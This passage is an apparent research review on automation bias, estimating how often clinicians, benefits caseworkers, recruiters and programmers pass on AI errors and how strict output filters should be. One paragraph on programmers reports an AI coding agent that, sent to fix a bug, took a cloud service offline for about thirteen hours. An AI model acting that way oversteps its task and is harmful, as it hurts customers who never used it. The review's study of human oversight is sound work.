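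Wrong advice may mislead doctors no more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The problem also predates language models. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of conventional decision-support software, in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely.

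A newer experiment found a much bigger difference between juniors and seniors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each a written report with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each trainee saw one version of each case.

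The ten trainees in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3 percent of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3 percent of the time with wrong ones. For the cancers, their correct decisions fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The ten senior trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7 percent with sensible estimates and 89.3 percent with wrong ones.

The senior trainees resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch's veterans did, probably because their task made the errors easier to see. The report described the findings in words, so they did not have to interpret an image, and the wrong estimates were far off. Anyone who understood the description could tell that the number did not fit. The seniors' median confidence in the AI estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1 when the estimate was wrong, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3. Experience probably protects best against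 errors that contradict something on the reviewer's screen. The ibuprofen draft is an error of this kind if the kidney disease is in the chart and the nurse has the chart open.

### Mistakes the doctors would have made anyway

Qazi, Dratsch and Dusunceli Atman all compared wrong advice with correct advice. Some of the difference they found is therefore help that the misled doctors didn't get, and only the rest is harm from the wrong advice. Separating the two requires knowing how the doctors would have done with no advice. Biro's simulation has the same limitation, since nobody in it answered the messages without a draft, and some of those physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

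Two studies suggest that clinicians given wrong AI advice do worse than they would unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. These are omission errors, and the sample is small. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations also lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

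In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses on the doctor's screen. In the other 120, it also listened and produced diagnoses, but the doctor never saw them. The researchers planted no wrong advice, so all the errors were the assistant's own.

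The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 29 of them (57 percent). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors made the matching mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent). The cases were hard, and the doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently, so the 57 percent does not measure how often doctors relayed the assistant's mistakes. The difference between the two groups was about 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the trial is too small to show that seeing the suggestion had any effect.

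This matters for the arithmetic of filters, which so far has counted every relayed flaw as one that a filter could have prevented. If a filter withholds a draft and the doctor then makes the same mistake unaided, the patient is no better off:

errors prevented = wrong suggestions withheld × (error rate when shown − error rate when hidden)

Withholding 100 wrong suggestions in the Madrid trial would prevent an estimated 17 errors, not 57, so looser filtering would lead to fewer extra errors than the relay rate implies. The correction should be largest for hard diagnoses, where doctors and models make similar mistakes, and small for a misspelt drug name, because a doctor writing her own reply would rarely make the same typo.

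The assistant also helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with it and 65 percent without it, although consultations took about a tenth longer. The benefit came from the harder cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. That is a worrying sign for routine work, but the researchers sorted the cases by how well the unassisted doctors did on them, which by itself makes the AI look better on hard cases and worse on easy ones. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

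In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, as a baseline, and then let them change each answer after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The errors in the advice were again the model's own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 31 of those the physician kept their answer.

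Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. One way to loosen safeguards is to drop the automatic fact check and show the worker the draft with its sources. These physicians did use the sources, and a citation that didn't fit made them wary, but one that appeared to fit made them much easier to mislead. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because questions where a wrong answer has a plausible source may also be harder.

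### A trial in working hospitals

No patient's care depended on the answers in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in real practice and did not find it. The randomised trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot called PreA, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with a history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for an average of 15 seconds before seeing the patient. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for patients without it.

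To check whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers used 876 of the specialists' clinical notes to train a program to tell the notes of PreA patients from the others. The program did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57. This score combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the groups.

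This test would probably have detected a change that ran through many notes, such as specialists pasting in the chatbot's phrases or ordering every test it listed. But the specialists could hardly paste anything, because the researchers had them view the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. Copying is easier in a patient portal or a call-centre chat, where the draft is already in the reply box.

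The test would not detect occasional wrong advice. Suppose 4 percent of PreA's reports contained a serious error and specialists accepted two thirds of those errors. About 15 of the 576 notes from PreA patients would then be wrong. Each would be wrong in a different way and written in the specialist's own words, so a program looking for a general difference between two sets of notes would not find them. Tao and colleagues did not count how many of PreA's reports were wrong, so the trial cannot yield a relay rate.

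The researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The two diagnoses agreed in 66.7 percent of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7 percent. In the rest, more than a quarter, the specialist had written no diagnosis. One would expect high agreement if both were usually right, but also if specialists usually went along with PreA. Specialists did pay attention to the reports, since 63 of the 72 who called PreA useful for their decisions named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features.

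There is still good reason to expect less automation bias here than in a simulation, because the specialists had the patient in front of them and could ask their own questions, so they did not depend on the report for information. A nurse answering a portal message has only the message, the chart and the draft.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

Human review makes most sense when the reviewer knows more than the model, which is no longer a safe assumption in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

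The gap is too large to ignore, but the physicians' score depends on which resources they can use. They could look things up in this comparison, whereas in a 2025 version they had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues and solved only 19.9 percent of cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Generalists in practice can also refer difficult cases to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better.

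Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses by making her own and comparing them. If the two make mistakes independently, then in 100 very hard cases, only the system is right in about 53 and only the physician is right in about 6. When just one of them is right, it is the system about nine times out of ten. She would therefore do best to defer to the system every time, even though this can look like automation bias. But her relay rate would then be 100 percent, and her review would provide no safeguard.

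Reviewers don't always defer to the AI, and this also leads to errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two later trials in which AI improved physicians' work, but physicians using AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

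In the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, the model's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians ended up right in 31 of those 92, so about two thirds of the model's wrong answers led to a wrong final answer, much as in Biro's simulation. But the physicians also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where the model was right, mostly because they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch. Their final answers were right 608 times, 36 fewer than if they had passed on the model's answers without any review.

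However, recognising a good diagnosis is often easier than finding one. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient in the Microsoft study who kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO, in which one model plays five doctors, one of whom is assigned to object, identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. A physician who would never have thought of scurvy can still check the diet and the test result once it is suggested. GPT-5's final explanation, which combined several factors, would give the physician much less to check.

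If a nurse's medical judgement is weaker than the model's, it therefore cannot justify a looser filter, but her knowledge of the patient may. In the simulation, the system could request the findings it needed, but in a clinic the decisive fact may be something the patient told the nurse last week. This knowledge helps her catch drafts that don't fit the patient, but it is little help in catching subtle medical errors.

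### How far planted errors resemble ordinary work

Planting errors is a good way to test whether competent people can miss a given flaw, and to compare groups or displays under equal conditions. The rates at which people miss the errors vary a great deal and are harder to apply to a workplace.

| Experiment | Share of the AI's advice that was wrong | How often the clinician was wrong after wrong advice |
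|---|---|---|
| Biro, drafted replies | 22% (planted) | 67% |
| Qazi, written cases | 50% (planted) | about 38% (estimate) |
| Dratsch, mammograms | 30% (planted) | 55–80%, depending on experience |
| Dusunceli Atman, imaging reports | 50% (planted) | 55% of juniors' decisions, 11% of seniors' |
| Cusacovich, simulated consultations | 36% (model's own errors) | 57% (same mistake as the AI) |
| Chanda, multiple-choice questions | 12.5% (model's own errors) | 66% |

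Errors were common in all of these experiments, as the middle column shows, because an experiment in which one draft in 240 is wrong would need thousands of drafts. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so real relay rates could be higher than these. Clinicians also have longer to build trust in an AI at work. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas a nurse may have seen a thousand good drafts.

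Other differences may have the opposite effect. In a simulation, no patient suffers if a volunteer sends a bad reply, and the volunteer has never met the patient. A family doctor who knows the child with ketoacidosis and will have to answer for the outcome may read more carefully. But people who know that researchers will check their work may also be more careful than usual. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

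The choice of errors matters at least as much. Researchers tend to plant clearly wrong advice because graders have to agree that it is wrong, but real drafts also contain vague or half-right advice that may be harder to spot. Biro and colleagues themselves call for research into which errors language models are likely to make, and in what circumstances. Studies that use a model's own errors avoid this problem, but Cusacovich and colleagues had to pick unusually difficult cases, and Chanda and colleagues used exam questions.

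The experiments also end when the clinician presses "send" or settles on an answer, and nobody in them played the patient who receives the reply. In a real clinic, a pharmacist might query the misspelt drug, and the parents of a sick child might go to hospital regardless of the message. The break-even ratio depends on both the relay rate and how often people act on the flaws that reach them, and these experiments can only be used to estimate the relay rate.

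## Experiments with benefits caseworkers and office staff

A caseworker at a charity may have to explain a dozen public programmes and cannot be an expert in all of them, whereas the clinicians in the earlier experiments worked in the field they had trained for. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 such caseworkers in California between May and July 2025. The caseworkers advise clients on SNAP, the US food-assistance programme formerly called food stamps, and help them apply, but a government office decides who gets the benefit.

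Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients. The questions were hard because their topics came from mistakes that auditors had found in real SNAP cases. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and a card beside it showed the client's age and disability status. The answer was yes for an older client on federal retirement or disability benefits and no for a younger client without a disability. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

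The chatbot was a simulation. The researchers collected answers to each question from two of OpenAI's models, and SNAP experts helped them choose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. By switching between the two, they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 percent. The errors therefore came from a model, as in the Madrid trial, but the researchers controlled how many each person saw. They picked the most plausible errors, which were probably harder to catch than average.

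| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy in the group | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even the poor ones raised it by 8. But in every group, the caseworkers scored lower than the chatbot whose answers they read.

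### What wrong suggestions did

The researchers had usable wrong suggestions for only 35 questions, which were harder than the rest. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38 percent of them right. With a wrong suggestion on the screen, caseworkers got 18.5 percent right, slightly less than they would have scored by guessing. (The paper's text puts the loss at 18 points, but its figures give 19.5.)

So 81.5 percent of wrong suggestions ended in a wrong answer. The relay rate may be lower, because some caseworkers may have rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong option. At a relay rate of 81.5 percent, under the break-even formula, a filter for caseworkers could pass only 1.2 times as many flaws as a filter for clients.

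Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on questions that caseworkers could usually answer without help. Accuracy fell from 75 to 30 percent on easy questions and from 22 to 13 percent on hard ones, where it had less room to fall. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the unaided group had done, so a question that this group got right by luck could count as easy. But accuracy also fell sharply, from 58 to 25 percent, on three questions that the researchers had chosen in advance and gave to everyone.

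Knowing the individual client is supposed to be a reviewer's main advantage over a filter. The answers to four questions, including the one about travel costs, depended on details on the client's card. Caseworkers got 33 percent of these right on their own and 7 percent after a wrong suggestion. The second figure comes from a small number of answers, and reading a card is not the same as knowing a client. Still, having the decisive fact on the screen did not protect caseworkers from wrong suggestions, and such a fact can only help a reviewer who knows which rule it affects.

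### When a filter should withhold a suggestion

These results make it possible to estimate when a filter should withhold a suggestion and leave the caseworker to answer alone. Withholding a wrong suggestion saves the accuracy that she would have lost by seeing it. Withholding a right one costs the accuracy that she would have gained. The two balance when:

chance that the suggestion is wrong = gain from a right suggestion ÷ (gain from a right suggestion + loss from a wrong one)

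Across all 35 questions, a correct suggestion added 34.9 points and an incorrect one subtracted 19.5. The filter should therefore withhold a suggestion only if it is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong.

| Questions | Right answers with no suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | With a right suggestion | Withhold if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 19% |
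| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 44% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 83% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 64% |

By this reasoning, the filter should be strictest on easy questions, where caseworkers mostly don't need help. On hard questions, almost any suggestion is worth showing. A cautious provider would probably restrict the tool most on hard questions instead. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. But if such a question is also hard, a caseworker answering from memory would usually get it wrong.

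The researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, but at work a caseworker with no suggestion could look up the rule or promise to call the client back. If looking things up raised unaided accuracy on hard questions from 22 to 50 percent, and caseworkers who had a suggestion didn't do it, the threshold for hard questions would fall from 83 to about 32 percent. How strict the filter should be therefore depends a lot on what caseworkers do when the tool gives them no suggestion.

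### Right suggestions that caseworkers rejected

Over the whole test, caseworkers answered correctly 78.7 percent of the time when the chatbot's suggestion was correct, so they rejected about one correct suggestion in five. They rejected correct suggestions more often on hard questions, where even caseworkers whose chatbot made no mistakes got only 65 percent right.

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy seems to level off once the chatbot is right more than about 80 percent of the time. The levelling off may be partly an illusion. Suppose that caseworkers respond to right and wrong suggestions in the same way however good the chatbot is overall. Their accuracy is then:

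caseworker accuracy = 78.7% × chatbot accuracy + 18.5% × (1 − chatbot accuracy)

The formula is a straight line, with each extra point of chatbot accuracy adding 0.6 points to the predicted score. It predicts scores of 56, 71 and 77 percent for the three groups with chatbots, and the actual scores were 57, 73 and 76 percent. The percentages in the formula come from the same data, so the line was bound to fit fairly well on average, but if scores had clearly levelled off, the last group would have scored well below it.

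Review made the answers worse in this test, whatever the shape of the curve. According to the formula, caseworkers improve on a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot is right less than about 46 percent of the time. If it is right 85 percent of the time, clients would get right answers at that rate by asking it directly, but only about 70 percent of the time through a caseworker. This assumes clients could word their questions as clearly as those in the test, which is doubtful.

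People may reject good advice because they are too sure of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. Telling people how good the AI is may not solve the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only from 37 to 50 percent. A stricter filter would not help either, because removing bad suggestions does not make people accept good ones.

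### How close the test was to real casework

A multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options, but a caseworker reading a chatbot's reply at work has to think of the alternatives herself, so she might miss even more errors than the participants did. But a live client can mention something that exposes a mistake, and will suffer if the caseworker gets it wrong. Nearly half of the participants normally use Google more than once a day, and they could not use it during the test. The researchers modelled the suggestions on a chatbot piloted in Los Angeles, but left out the policy quotations that caseworkers saw in that pilot.

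Halfway through, 37 percent of participants failed an attention check that required choosing an answer they would otherwise be unlikely to pick. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers also have many demands on their attention. Leaving them out changes little, so careless participants do not explain the harm. Among those who passed, accuracy after a wrong suggestion was 20.6 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in the main analysis, and on easy questions it fell even more steeply, from 79 to 24 percent.

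The caseworkers also said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The test is therefore a poor guide to how they handle routine questions, but a fairly good one for unfamiliar questions, which they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about.

### Whether agreement follows accuracy

After the test, caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct. Their estimates barely correlated with the actual shares (0.04, or 0.13 among those who passed the attention check). On average they guessed 76 percent, while the actual average was 86 percent.

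Caseworkers also followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. Agreement was consistently a little lower for the worst chatbots, but the differences were not significant. A caseworker's record of accepting earlier suggestions predicted whether she would accept the next one better than the chatbot's quality did.

An employer who tracks only the acceptance rate could therefore miss a serious decline in quality. If nurses send 70 percent of drafts unchanged before and after a clinic loosens its filter, the clinic might conclude that nothing has changed, even if nurses now send twice as many flawed drafts.

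Stable agreement is only weak evidence against the theory that reviewers relax when errors are rare. The theory predicts that caseworkers with nearly perfect chatbots would agree more often, and they did not. However, nobody told the caseworkers whether their answers were right, and a low error rate they had not noticed is unlikely to have made them relax. Errors were also not as rare as in the clinic example, where one suggestion in 240 was wrong. One condition had a single error in 45 suggestions, and it came at question 43 or 44. The 51 caseworkers with the best chatbots saw only 49 wrong suggestions between them, too few to show whether they caught a smaller share.

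Caseworkers whose chatbot was wrong almost half the time still followed it nearly as often as the others followed theirs. This is stronger evidence against the opposite hope, that reviewers will make up for a looser filter by becoming more careful.

Feedback might change this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct, and found out immediately if they were right. They got steadily better at it, even when the researchers made high confidence mean lower accuracy. A caseworker doesn't get that immediate feedback if she learns of a mistake only when a client's application fails, or never learns of it.

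### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

An older experiment told people how accurate the AI was and gave them some feedback. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so there was a correct answer for each one. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and their instructions gave the figure. In twelve practice rounds, eight of which included the AI's advice, all of them learned whether their decisions were correct.

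These recruiters did adjust, following the weakest AI in 53 percent of decisions, the better one in 74 percent and the near-perfect one in 85 percent. The 53 percent is strangely low, though, because recruiters who ignored the weakest AI and made independent mistakes at their unaided rate would still have agreed with it about 61 percent of the time. They may have gone against it on purpose, or the paper's measure of following the AI may include only some kinds of agreement. Either way, calculating a relay rate from these figures would be risky.

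Dell'Acqua proposes a simple model of why a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can read an application carefully, which takes effort, or trust the AI and accept some risk of error. As the AI improves, the risk is more often too small to justify the effort. The recruiter then stops reading some applications in which careful reading would have caught a mistake, and accuracy can fall as a result. The model assumes that a careful recruiter is always right, whereas the real recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain if careful reading only made mistakes less likely.

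The recruiters spent less time on each application with the better AI, about 19 seconds compared with 30 seconds with the weakest one. The effect on their decisions is much less certain. Their accuracy was about 75.4 percent with the weakest AI and 74.4 percent with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weakest AI scored higher on a measure that also counted their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong.

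Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the advantage of the weaker AI would replicate. The recruiters' instructions also praised the two AIs in slightly different words, so the percentages may not have caused the difference. Collins adds that recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have done far better if they had accepted all its recommendations. They overrode it often enough to lose about ten points, much like the caseworkers with good chatbots. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a provider can keep reviewers alert by letting more errors through.

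A newer experiment also found that people react to errors they can see, but not very strongly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the AI had kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, so the bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions for the AI themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

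Half of the participants saw the AI fail on the simplest diagrams and half on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. Bids measure whether people want to use an AI at all, and someone who wants to use it may still check each answer. But if the finding carries over to caseworkers, seeing a chatbot get an easy question wrong would not make them especially wary of it, even though its mistakes on easy questions hurt them most.

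### Consultants with a task beyond the AI's ability

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without AI. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work. On a complex management problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants with the AI did worse than those without it, by an average of 19 percentage points according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*.

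The comparison group had no AI, so this loss is harm from using it and not just missing help. The consultants were skilled and used to this kind of work, and they could question the AI rather than only accept or reject a single suggestion. But they had no way to tell that this problem was different from those the AI could handle. A model may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally difficult to a person, which is the "jagged frontier" of the title.

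Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks AI gets wrong today. But it suggests that even experienced staff may not be able to tell which tasks a model does well. An employer who wants to loosen a filter only for those tasks would therefore have to test the model on each kind of task.

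## Studies of programmers who use coding assistants

A flaw in AI-written code that the programmer misses can harm everyone who uses the software. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers write code with an AI assistant. One asked for a feature that lets website users update their profiles. The AI's code didn't check whose profile it was changing, so any user could have edited anyone else's, but the engineer noticed the flaw immediately.

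The people affected may not know that AI was involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents with AI agents. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug but took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent.

The case for looser filtering should still be strongest when the intermediary is a programmer. A programmer can run the code before release and other software can check it, whereas a nurse can't test a reply before sending it. But insecure code usually works, so running it doesn't reveal the flaw. Most of the research is about these flaws.

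### Two early experiments with different results

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in which security mistakes are common. Thirty-three could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without AI. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. In a database task, 36 percent of them left the program open to SQL injection, in which text typed by an attacker runs as a database command, compared with 7 percent of those without AI. On average, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure than the others did in every task. These percentages are rough because the comparison group had only 14 people, and the difference across all tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

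Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found hardly any difference in security between code written with and without an assistant. In their study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of them saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The researchers concluded that the assisted group's rate of severe security bugs per line of code was at most 10 percent higher than the other group's. The assisted group's average rate was lower.

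The programming language explains part of the disagreement. Perry's one task in C showed no clear difference either, and nobody copied the assistant's code directly in that task, partly because it often answered in another language. The type of assistant probably matters too. Perry's participants could copy whole answers, whereas Sandoval's saw short completions. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) later compared both types in a study of 30 professionals, using tools that suggested insecure code. Those with the chat-style tool were more likely to include insecure code.

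Counting bugs per line also misses the total number of bugs, which matters to end users. In Sandoval's study, the assisted students wrote 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe bugs. The other students, a group of about the same size, wrote 139, with 290 severe bugs. The rates per function are almost equal, at 2.2 and 2.1, but the assisted group produced about 56 percent more severe bugs that users could run into, because it finished more functions and unfinished ones can't harm anyone.

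### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The flaw rate of generated code is the share of the AI's suggestions that have something wrong with them. Published figures vary widely. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later test in which 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security checks and newer models did no better than older ones. The figures depend heavily on the tasks, because some give a model far more opportunities to make a security mistake than others.

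The acceptance rate, such as the 30 percent for users of JetBrains editors, includes both good and bad suggestions, so it doesn't determine the relay rate, even when combined with the flaw rate. Suppose a programmer sees 1,000 suggestions, of which 400 are flawed, and accepts 300. The relay rate is zero if all 300 are sound, and 75 percent if all 300 are flawed and nobody corrects them later.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of AI-written files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which 12.1 percent of the Python files had a detectable weakness. The gap between this figure and the 45 percent does not show that programmers caught almost three quarters of the flaws. The 45 percent comes from security tests, while the GitHub files include plenty of code that gives little opportunity for a security mistake. The analysis also could count only weaknesses detectable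 in the files.

Sandoval and colleagues tracked one bug from suggestion to finished program in the files of 24 students who used a coding assistant. The bug was a mistake in copying an item's name, which can leave the program using memory it has already freed. The tool suggested it 230 times and the students accepted it 53 times, or 23 percent. That rate can be misleading as a measure of how carefully the students reviewed suggestions, because the tool kept repeating itself. One student saw the bug 69 times and accepted it five times. All 24 students had at least one copy of the bug in their final file, though seven had written it themselves before the tool suggested it.

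These 24 were the students who ended up with the bug, so we can't tell from the count how many others saw it and avoided it. But their cases show that a relay rate for code has to count a bad line as passed on even if the programmer rejects it nine times before accepting it.

### How often developers catch insecure code

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) came closest to measuring a relay rate. In the study, 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, they had an imitation of ChatGPT that suggested MD5, an outdated method that gives stolen passwords little protection. Among those who were warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32 percent still accepted a weak solution. At that relay rate, a filter could pass about three times as many flaws as it could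 without a reviewer, without more of them reaching the end user. The rate would probably be higher for subtler flaws that nobody points out, since these developers were warned and MD5 is a well-known mistake.

Developers often check AI-generated code less than their opinions of AI would suggest. In 2023, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues gave 21 computer science students a similar task and recorded their screens (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). Fourteen students said they did not trust AI suggestions about security, yet only two checked every snippet before using it.

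ChatGPT advised one student in this study to store passwords with bcrypt, which is secure, but the student couldn't get the necessary library to work and asked for a method that didn't need one. The replacement was much weaker, and the student's solution scored 2 out of 7 for security. A filter that checked only ChatGPT's first answer would have found no problem.

In the sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed, none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although they had just been interviewed about it. Only two noticed a security problem that the task description hadn't mentioned. One was the engineer with the profile page, and the other asked the AI whether there were any further concerns. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with it when it still had flaws. These figures count engineers rather than flaws. One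 of the engineers also said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his actual job.

Surveys can't fill this gap. In *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81 percent of developers surveyed said they had seen insecure suggestions from tools that propose the next edit. That could mean that developers are good at spotting such suggestions or that the suggestions are very common, and the survey can't count the ones developers missed.

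### Flaws that appear with or without AI

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but none wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. Only three acknowledged that the program they wrote with Copilot was insecure, and only eight acknowledged this about the one they wrote without it. The difference was not significant.

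In the connection task, for example, every program failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the right server. Withholding Copilot's code would not have prevented this flaw, because developers also left out the check when they wrote the code themselves. As in the Madrid trial with family doctors, judging by the relay rate alone would overstate what a filter could achieve.

Although Copilot did not make the typical program less secure, it increased the number of insecure programs that worked. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot finished a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The two-hour limit exaggerates this difference, since a developer at work would probably keep going until the program ran.

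For some flaws, the assistant is better than the person reviewing it. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. The overall security scores did not differ significantly, but some of the individual flaws did become less common:

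| Flaw in the finished website | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Lets an attacker's text run as code on a page | 79% | 76% |
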